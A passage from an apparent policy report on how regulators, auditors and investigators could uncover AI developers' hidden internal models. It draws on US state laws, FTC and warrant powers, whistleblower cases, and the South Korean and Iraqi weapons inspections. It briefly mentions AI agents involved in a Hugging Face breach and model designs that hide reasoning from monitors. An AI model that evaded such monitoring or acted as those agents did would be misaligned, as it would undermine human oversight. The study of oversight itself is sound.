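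New York's law could become the most useful of the three without another vote by the legislature. The law (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. The office could perhaps use this power to require a list of all large training runs. The law's registration form asks for owners, addresses and contacts, and does not mention models. A company that files false information can be charged $1,000 a day until it corrects the form.

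Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency lacks such broad power to make rules. The law firm also warns that both laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

State attorneys general also have older powers to subpoena records. California's attorney general, for example, can use section 11180 of the state's Government Code. That section would allow a much wider search than SB 53 does, but the attorney general would first need some reason to investigate.

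### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first state to require an outside party to check a company's compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit by an independent third party from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The company chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

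The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the task, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. These materials could reveal a hidden model if the auditor interprets the task broadly. To check whether a company manages the risks of its internal models, the auditor needs to know which internal models exist, and job logs and chip records are an obvious way to find out. A company might reply that its list of models is enough. The law does not settle this, so the first few audits may set the standard.

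The Illinois Act's audit requirement refers only to the section on safety frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor would examine how the company plans to identify incidents but might not have to check whether it reported each one.

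Companies can make the auditor work on their premises and forbid notes and copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they make it harder to compare two versions of a document or prove later that a document has changed. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. If an auditor found an undisclosed model and the company called it a trade secret, the state might learn only that something had been redacted and the general reason why.

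California passed two auditing laws in September 2026, and neither requires anyone to be audited. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law gives them a small incentive to do so, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's having had an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

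The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, according to CalMatters, and the state can remove those who break the rules. Both laws regulate auditors more than laboratories. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements.

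According to DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a similar proposal, a draft "Great American AI Act". Under it, the federal government would license auditors, and large developers would have to hire them. In July it was still only a discussion draft.

### The models that federal testing misses

Federal policy has focused on models that companies plan to release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary scheme in which the government can test powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department lifted most of the restrictions by the end of the month.

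*Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that the two measures share a loophole for internal models. The testing scheme does not cover an internal model with no planned release. The export controls did not cover successors, so foreign employees barred from Mythos 5 could have used a better model that the government did not know about. The institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of anything public. It also says the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released a model.

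No federal law entitles the government to be told about models known only to their developer's staff, which the institute calls "undisclosed". The institute proposes three ways to change that. The government could extend the voluntary scheme to internal models. The President could require leading companies to submit them for testing. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best internal models, including test scores and how much computing power the models use. Each option would apply to a model as soon as it equals or beats the company's previous best on a classified government test, even in the middle of training.

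The argument about the loophole is convincing, but the remedies would work much better with honest companies than with dishonest ones. The duty depends on a model's test scores, so a company that wanted to hide a model could avoid the duty by not running the test. The third option is the most useful against concealment, because an auditor could compare the reported computing power with chip purchases and electricity bills.

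The trigger would also miss some dangerous projects. The classified test currently measures hacking ability, so a model trained only for biology might score poorly on it. A company might also have to report a new "best" model every few days, since a model normally improves throughout training. A threshold based on training computation would be easier to apply, though it would miss small models.

The institute does not identify a statute that would let the President impose the second option or any compulsory version of the third. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial readiness, to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act authorized that requirement. Government access also creates a security risk, because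 each additional agency that can use an unreleased model is another place from which a spy might steal it.

### Orders, subpoenas and warrants

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, can already ask about internal models. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer written questions, optionally under oath, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. If the FTC suspects one, it can issue a civil investigative demand under section 20, which can also require documents and testimony. In 2023 it sent OpenAI such a demand about ChatGPT.

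If a company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the order, and courts usually do. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. An agency may even investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

The FTC could probably require a laboratory to list every training run above a certain size, with each run's purpose and the staff who used the resulting model. It would have to connect the demand to something it regulates. For example, if a company had told customers that it tests all its models before using them internally, a list of its models would be clearly relevant to whether that claim was true.

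The company would still search its own records, as it does under the EU's rules, but the people who write a false answer face a greater personal risk in the United States. Knowingly lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20. An engineer asked to sign a false list of training runs therefore has good reason to refuse, even if the chief executive might accept a fine for the company.

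An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the attack did not prompt the inquiry, which may cover much more than hacking. The FTC is more likely to find an undisclosed project if its demands cover all internal models rather than only the products and incidents it already knows about.

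Congress can also compel evidence. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator acting alone can only ask for records. Compelling them requires a subpoena from a committee or authorised subcommittee. The inquiry must also serve a legislative purpose, which is easy to show while Congress is considering AI laws. Refusing a subpoena is a crime with a maximum sentence of a year, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

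Congressional committees do not consider themselves bound by legal privilege. A committee could therefore ask for the correspondence between OpenAI's investigators and its lawyers in the German wiki case. An inquiry limited to the breach would help establish what managers knew about the agents involved, but it would be unlikely to uncover an unrelated project.

A criminal search warrant is the only one of these powers that lets officials search for themselves. Under the Fourth Amendment, investigators must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a particular crime in a particular place. They can then copy whole drives and examine them later, instead of relying on the company to choose what to hand over. Under *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), they can also search a cloud provider or data centre that is not a suspect.

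The main obstacle to a search is that it requires evidence of a crime. Breaking SB 53 leads to a civil penalty, and keeping an internal model secret is usually lawful. Investigators might suspect illegal hacking, but the federal hacking law generally requires intent, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend their agents to attack anybody. A civil inquiry could provide a stronger basis for a search if it produced evidence that somebody had lied to the FTC or deleted records after receiving a subpoena.

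The White House accord of 29 September has none of this force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The government cannot fine a company for leaving a model out of its audit. A public promise can still have legal consequences. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could try the same argument against a company that advertised an independent audit while hiding a model from the auditor.

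### Could officials arrive unannounced?

A surprise visit gives a company less time to delete records or rename jobs. Three Supreme Court decisions limit what officials could do on arrival.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector tried to enter the non-public area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none. The Court sided with the owner, although federal law had authorised the inspection. It also made such warrants fairly easy to get, since an agency needs only signs of a violation or a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect, not evidence of a crime. The agency can obtain the warrant in advance without telling the owner.

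If Congress created an AI inspectorate, *Barlow's* would allow it to make surprise visits with a warrant. The agency might choose data centres at random from those above a certain size, which would also stop a company from inferring from a visit that somebody had informed on it. American law already provides for warrants in chemical weapons inspections. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI development, so today a judge would have no inspection scheme on which to base a warrant.

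*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows some inspections without a warrant. Police had entered a Brooklyn junkyard, asked for the owner's licence and records, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" business, whose owners should expect inspections. Even then, the inspections must serve a substantial government interest, that interest must require visits without a warrant, and the law must limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

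AI developers would be hard to fit into this exception because present laws mostly require them to publish documents and report incidents, which is far from close regulation. A government could still argue that the risks are serious and that digital evidence is easy to delete. A licensing system with regular inspections would strengthen that argument, though the courts might take years to accept it.

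The third case makes that even less likely. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand or face punishment. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. The state cannot punish a business outside these industries for refusing a demand for records until the business has had a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker.

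Under *Patel*, an official could not demand a list of training runs from an AI company on the spot and fine an employee for refusing. The Court suggested that police could guard a hotel register while a judge considered the request. At an AI laboratory, officials would instead have to freeze the job logs and block deletions. This would be harder than guarding a register because many people can alter the logs remotely, so an AI inspection law would work better if it let a court order the company to preserve them before inspectors arrived.

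None of these limits apply if the company consents. A government could ask for consent in advance, for example as a condition of a defence contract.

### What employees can safely reveal

Officials can use any power to demand records more effectively when they know what to ask for, and employees are the people most likely to tell them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for warning the attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with responsibility for the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

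These rules protect only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who assigns chips to jobs, and so sees the training runs, may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of the law to the government. Neither the rules nor section 1102.5 would protect safety staff or the engineer for reporting a hidden project that breaks no law and poses no obvious danger.

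Somebody who reports a secret model will almost certainly reveal trade secrets. A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives people immunity if they disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect somebody who tells a journalist or an outside researcher.

Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an area where Illinois goes further. The clearer difference is that Illinois also protects employees who report to its emergency management agency. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there must rely on the state's general law.

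In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a case involving outside contacts that these laws don't clearly protect. The Wall Street Journal reports that the three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had warned colleagues about new designs that would lead models to write down less of their reasoning. In August Balesni helped write a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak worked with Greenblatt on the Hugging Face investigation.

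On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

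OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. It said the use of Signal was unauthorised but was not the only reason. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say nobody explained in writing what they were alleged to have mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

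The published evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages are a common precaution in Silicon Valley, as Korbak says, but they erased records that might have cleared the researchers. The file from OpenAI's leak investigation would probably be the best remaining evidence.

SB 53 might protect the warnings the three gave inside the company, since they probably count as staff responsible for safety risks. A court would still have to decide whether an objection to a future design concerned a specific and substantial danger. The law would not protect conversations with Greenblatt, because he was neither a public official nor a colleague at OpenAI.

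Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Illinois's new law will give an independent auditor access to every large developer's records each year, but it leaves the same gap because it does not include the auditor among the people whom employees may safely tell about a danger or a violation.

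## Telling weapons programmes from laboratory research in South Korea and Iraq

An auditor who obtains an AI company's records still has to interpret them. Weapons inspectors have long had the same problem, because uranium, bacteria and laboratory equipment can be used for either research or weapons. In South Korea in 2004, inspectors found unreported experiments and had to judge whether they were part of a weapons programme. In Iraq in 1995, inspectors correctly inferred from missing supplies that there was a hidden programme. Governments made a similar inference about Iraqi weapons in 2003, but were wrong because the weapons no longer existed.

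### Small experiments in South Korea

South Korea has to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert such material to weapons. On 23 August 2004 its government told the Agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons usually need around 90%.

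In November 2004, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei gave the Agency's governing board a report titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*. According to South Korea, its scientists had used lasers on 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and obtained 200 mg of enriched uranium, less than the weight of an aspirin tablet. The average enrichment was 10.2% and the highest 77%.

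The Agency asked for voluntary visits to KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both. In February 2004 a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors wider access. They entered the centre in March, but South Korea did not let them take environmental samples, which can reveal microscopic traces of nuclear material. It also repeated that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. The government says it discovered the experiments only in June. If so, the officials who gave that assurance may have believed it.

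After the August admission, the Agency sent three teams in ten weeks. They interviewed scientists, examined records, took samples and sealed the main parts of the dismantled equipment. They visited the companies that had made the laser components, and traced the uranium to a chemical plant and a former coal mine. The Agency modelled the equipment on a computer and found that it could have produced the enrichment levels South Korea had reported. The first sample results also showed an average enrichment of about 10%.

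During the visits, inspectors found work that South Korea had left out of its August declaration. It had declared three experiments from early 2000, but the Agency counted at least ten related ones since 1993. Scientists had also made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s. Inspectors verified that 133 kg remained. The enrichment experiments had used 3.5 kg of the missing 21 kg, and the Agency was still examining the high production losses that South Korea reported. It could not confirm how much metal the scientists had made, because South Korea had dismantled all three metal laboratories in 1994.

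South Korea said the material in one sample came from the coal mine, but it was depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than any natural ore. South Korea sent more information on 8 November, and the Agency had not finished assessing it when ElBaradei reported.

The Agency's own samples had exposed an older experiment with plutonium, the other main bomb material. Plutonium forms when uranium spends time in a reactor, and chemists can then separate it. In November 1997, samples from a research reactor site in Seoul contained two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The technique was fairly new, so the Agency treated the result with caution. When it raised the finding in 1999, South Korea acknowledged nothing. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. In March 2004, South Korea admitted that scientists had dissolved a small fuel assembly in 1982 to study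 how to separate the plutonium.

South Korea estimated that the assembly had contained 0.7 g of plutonium and that less than 40 mg ended up in the solution. Its records from the time were wrong. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 placed the assembly in the reactor core, although the scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 South Korea reported it as discarded and never irradiated. Officials said that no operating records or technical reports of the experiment survived, but the samples confirmed that the separation had taken place no later than 1982.

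### Why the case stopped at the IAEA's Board

These quantities were tiny by weapons standards. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb. The fuel assembly contained less than a ten-thousandth of that. The enriched uranium contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, compared with a threshold of 25 kg.

In his report, ElBaradei nevertheless called this a matter of "serious concern". Enrichment and plutonium separation are the two routes to bomb material, and South Korea had repeatedly failed to report such work between 1982 and 2000. In South Korea's favour, he cited the small quantities, the corrected declarations, the active cooperation since August, and the lack of any indication that the experiments had continued.

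On 26 November the Board said it shared ElBaradei's concern (IAEA, 2004), but it did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Agency's statute provides for a referral when the Board finds non-compliance. ElBaradei's report listed "failures" and avoided the term "non-compliance", which probably made it easier for the Board to criticise South Korea without referring the case.

Critics thought the Board had been too lenient. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea escaped the consequences through a diplomatic campaign, and that its officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report. Any such pressure failed, since the report includes even the 77% figure. The article quotes David Albright, an American expert on nuclear proliferation, who argued that enrichment so close to bomb grade showed that "someone wanted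 to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons".

Albright's inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The 77% shows the lasers worked, and a scientist who only wanted to test the method would also have hoped for a high figure. Albright's "someone" may have been the head of the institute rather than the government. South Korea said only KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. The Agency planned to investigate this further. When the Board made its decision, it had good evidence about the quantities and much weaker evidence about who had wanted the work done and why.

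### Iraq's missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to declare everything connected with them. A new body, the UN Special Commission, checked the declarations. Iraq said that its military biology had consisted of ten people who did basic research and produced ten papers.

In autumn 1994 the Commission reviewed all its evidence and tried to draw up a material balance, according to FAS, an American scientists' organisation. A material balance compares what came in with what inspectors can trace:

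unexplained amount = imports + production − use − confirmed losses − remaining stock

The most revealing item was complex growth medium, a nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but a weapons plant needs it in bulk. According to Commission figures that the United Nations (1995) published in April, an Iraqi procurement agency imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 tonnes unexplained.

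Iraq said it had bought the growth medium for hospital laboratories. By its own declarations, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted almost 200 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, and the hospitals would have used about one tonne in that time.

The evidence counted against Iraq's claim that the order was a one-off mistake, although clerks do sometimes order far too much. The medium came in drums of 25–100 kg, whereas hospitals normally receive packages of 1 kg or less because it spoils quickly once opened. The order left out the types that hospitals used most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria. The health ministry kept buying its own small packages, and Iraq bought more medium in bulk in 1989 and 1990.

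Iraq's explanation for the missing 17 tonnes was no better. It said it had sent the medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had tried to resupply the affected hospitals, although Iraq still had plenty of the same medium in good condition. Iraq produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

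Other purchases suggested the same purpose. Iraq had bought a dryer that could produce particles small enough to spread a biological agent efficiently, and a supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains suited to weapons. At Al Hakam, supposedly an animal feed factory, the plans for the animal house included expensive filters for the air going in and out. The Commission concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the medium to make biological weapons. It was right to be cautious, since the balance could show that 17 tonnes were missing but not where they had gone.

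### Iraq's admissions in 1995

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq's account changed completely within seven weeks. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two biological agents, but denied putting them in weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. Three days later Hussein Kamel, a general who had headed the weapons programmes, left for Jordan.

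On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison that can cause liver cancer. It blamed Kamel for hiding all this. The missing medium probably helped force the first admission, but Iraq seems to have revealed the weapons because it expected Kamel to do so.

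On 20 August the Commission's chairman complained publicly that Iraq had handed over no documents to support its new account. Shortly afterwards an Iraqi general directed him to a farm said to have belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, inspectors found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and weapons components. Iraq had always said it had destroyed all such records. The Commission doubted that the collection was complete, because it contained nothing from the defence ministry's archives.

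The documents and interviews also showed how Iraq had made false accounts add up. In 1992, Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles, but it had destroyed only 83. It added the other six to conceal missile tests and its own production of engines. Because of these invented losses, the declaration matched the known imports. An auditor should therefore check reported losses as carefully as remaining stock.

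Correcting one balance could also upset another. When Iraq reclassified some declared chemical munitions as biological, the Commission's figures for chemical weapons were no longer valid. The inputs were uncertain too. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts Iraq's total imports of growth medium before 1991 at 42 tonnes.

### The mistake of 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In a report the following month, the Commission told the United Nations that it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side" of it. Iraq claimed that it had destroyed these weapons in 1991 on an oral order whose date nobody could remember.

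Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a new UN body led by Hans Blix. In December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, most of them reprints. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council that the declaration omitted a table listing an import of 650 kg of growth medium, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Somebody had renumbered the pages, so the omission looked deliberate. An Iraqi air force document recorded 6,500 fewer chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran than Iraq had declared. The 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

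Blix did not treat these gaps as proof that Iraq still had weapons. He said in December that without more evidence "one cannot have confidence" that none remained (UN News, *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*). By February his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said of the missing weapons (UN News, *No illicit weapons found so far*, 2003).

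The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. MERIP, a publisher of critical research on the Middle East, accused the Bush administration of turning "a case for concern into a case for war". It argued that the administration confused what Iraq could have produced before 1991 with what Iraq did produce. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, alleged an anthrax stockpile more than five times the largest quantity Blix had mentioned. The administration's case did not rest only on missing records, as American intelligence also relied on a source who described mobile factories for biological weapons.

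After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched for the weapons. Its leader, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The Group's chapter *Biological Warfare* reports no direct evidence of a new biological weapons programme after 1996. The Group also judged the source on mobile factories unreliable and concluded that two suspicious trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

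The Group couldn't complete the material balance either, even with Iraq's officials in custody. It never established how much agent each plant had made, how much of it had gone into weapons or how much of it staff had destroyed. The gap in the accounts remained even though the stockpile was almost certainly gone.

Some of the reasons were mundane. Nobody had kept records of which agent went into which warhead. Staff had dumped bacteria at a site they never declared, and others had driven tanks of botulinum toxin around Baghdad on a truck until autumn 1991. An honest account would have exposed earlier lies. On the eve of the war, in late 2002, Iraq had no stockpile, but officials reportedly still collected 16 boxes of documents that showed discrepancies in the munitions figures, so that the intelligence service could hide or dispose of them.

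The Iraq Survey Group's findings also have weaknesses. The group acknowledged that its account of the secret destruction depended heavily on one scientist, Mahmud Bilal, who had supervised it. Another chapter, *Regime Strategic Intent*, warns that many detainees feared prosecution and avoided sensitive subjects. The evidence is strong that Iraq had no stockpiles, but searchers found a small number of old chemical munitions, and an official had kept some bacterial seed stocks until 2003.

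### Why a gap has several explanations

If 17 tonnes of growth medium or 6,500 bombs are missing from the records, somebody may be hiding them, or may have destroyed them in secret, used them earlier than declared, or miscounted. A subordinate may also have reported production that never took place. The gap favours one of these explanations over the others only if it would be more likely under that explanation.

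Suppose, using invented figures, that Iraq's records had a 90% chance of being this incomplete if it still had anthrax, and an 80% chance if it had secretly destroyed its stock. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the incomplete records would raise the chance of hidden anthrax from 50% to only about 53%. Freshly made anthrax would have been far better evidence, because a country that had stopped production in 1991 could hardly have had any.

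The Commission's inference in 1995 was better because the Commission was asking whether Iraq had ever run a weapons programme. It could also compare the imports with hospital needs, packaging and other purchases, partly from suppliers' records. In 2003 the question was whether weapons still existed. A gap from before 1991 could show that Iraq had once had the means to make them, but not what had happened to them since.

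The gap did show that Iraq had broken its obligations, because the Security Council required a full account whether or not Iraq had weapons. Blix suggested other records that could help fill it, including budgets, requests for funds, letters of credit and shipping documents. He also wanted to interview the people involved, but all 11 whom his team invited to private interviews in Baghdad refused to speak without an Iraqi official present or outside a government office.

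### Tests for concealed work

Inspectors looked for much the same things in South Korea and Iraq, although the reports on the two countries do not set out a formal checklist.

| Test | South Korea | Iraq's biological programme |
|---|---|---|
| Scale against stated purpose | 200 mg of enriched uranium, plausible for a laboratory study | Almost 200 years' supply of growth medium for hospitals |
| Continuity | At least ten related experiments from 1993 to 2000, with no sign of later ones | Research from 1985, production from 1988, filled weapons by the end of 1990 |
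| Authorisation | The institute's president, according to South Korea | The defence ministry |
| Funding | Part of a wider project on separating isotopes | A dedicated factory and a state procurement agency |
| False statements | Denied using nuclear material and misreported the fuel assembly | Denied an offensive programme and "recreated" documents |
| Missing records | None left from the plutonium experiment, according to officials | Claimed to have destroyed everything, but hid over half a million pages |

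Scale is most informative when the stated purpose requires a measurable amount. Inspectors could work out how much growth medium Iraq's hospitals needed. They could not work out how much plutonium the South Korean experiment needed, because South Korea said the scientists had done it purely out of scientific interest.

Continuity is harder to judge because ordinary research also proceeds in steps. KAERI's scientists evaporated uranium, studied how it absorbed light, and then separated its isotopes, which is the order anyone would follow. The best evidence of a weapons programme is a step that only such a programme would need. Iraq tested bombs on animals and filled missile warheads, and inspectors found nothing comparable in South Korea.

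Authorisation and funding often leave records in several offices, so they are hard to hide completely. In Iraq, the Commission found at least $100 million in undeclared purchases for the country's main chemical weapons plant. A small project can still go unnoticed within a legitimate budget, as the laser experiments did within KAERI's isotope work.

False statements and missing records are good evidence that somebody has something to hide, but weak evidence of what it is. Iraq lied in early 1995 to protect a weapons programme, and it hid documents in 2002 even though it had no stockpile. South Korea also failed both tests, yet the Agency found no sign of continuing work. An investigator should therefore give these two tests less weight than the first four when deciding what a project was for, and more weight when deciding whether anyone concealed it.

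### An unlisted training job

None of the sources on South Korea or Iraq discusses AI. This section applies their tests to an AI laboratory by analogy, and the following case is invented.

A laboratory gives an auditor a list of all its training runs from the past year. The job logs show a run missing from the list, called "rk-test-7", which used 64 chips for nine days. The researcher who started it says it was a side experiment on mixing training data. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% efficiency, the run used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a five-hundredth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

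The auditor can first compare the job with similar experiments. If the laboratory normally tests data mixtures on eight chips for a day, this job was 72 times as large. The researcher may have a good explanation, since some effects appear only in larger models. But the reason should appear in a plan, a results file or at least a message to a colleague.

The name suggests at least six earlier jobs. If each trained a separate small model from scratch, the series looks like ordinary trial and error. If each continued training the model saved by the previous job, they were a single run divided into parts, and the auditor should add up their computation. Forty linked jobs of this size would come to 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The auditor should also find out whether anybody used the finished model for other work, such as writing the company's code, because people don't usually use a model from a side experiment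 that way.

The job took about 13,800 chip-hours, or roughly $35,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. A senior researcher might be able to spend that much without asking anyone. Approval from an executive or money from several teams' budgets would suggest a more organised project. If only the head of the research group had approved it, the auditor would face the same uncertainty as the IAEA did with KAERI's president, and would need to find out whether the company's leaders knew.

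The missing entry could have an innocent cause. Perhaps the script that compiled the list skipped every job with "test" in its name. The auditor can rerun the script and see whether it also drops hundreds of trivial jobs. If the new list includes "rk-test-7", somebody must have removed the entry afterwards, which would be much harder to explain.

The saved model may be gone as well. If the laboratory deletes all small models after 30 days, the auditor learns nothing from its absence, which is equally likely whether the job was a side experiment or part of a hidden programme. If somebody deleted only this model, on the day after the company learned of the audit, its absence is strong evidence of concealment, but the auditor still would not know what the model could do. The auditor would have to look for backups, evaluation results and staff messages or, for a larger run, account for the chips.

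The comparison with uranium has limits. The 200 mg of enriched uranium was useless for a bomb, and making more would have taken a lot of equipment. A trained model can be copied in minutes, and a little extra training can remove the safeguards from an existing large model. The auditor should therefore find out which model the job started from before judging the job's risk by its size. South Korea's plutonium could also be dated from samples, whereas anyone with the right access can change the date on a computer file.

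If the jobs were separate, used little compute and are missing from the records because of a careless script, the auditor can record a failure to report without finding concealment. If the jobs were linked, the model was used later and records were deleted selectively, these facts together would justify a finding that the laboratory had hidden a project. If the evidence is mixed, the auditor should report both explanations and name the records needed to decide between them.

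## Short-notice inspections that protect secrets

An AI company that opens its records to inspectors may expose its most valuable secrets. Governments faced the same problem when they negotiated the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. They agreed to short-notice inspections of any suspected site, under rules that let the site hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons. As of July 2025 no government had ever requested such an inspection, so the evidence on how well the rules work comes from practice exercises.

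### A challenge inspection hour by hour

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention and routinely inspects the chemical plants that its member states declare. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not.

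The treaty annex in FAS's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the request to name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The request can leave out the exact location at first. The OPCW's Director-General must acknowledge it within an hour, and then chooses a team that includes no citizens of the requesting or inspected country.

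The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection within 12 hours if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither country in the dispute may take part. Reporting on a workshop of 28 experts in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) points out that an absent member in effect votes for the inspection. If the Council had to approve each inspection instead, a suspected country could block one by persuading its friends to stay away.

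For a site that the country has not declared, the treaty then sets the following main time limits, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country.

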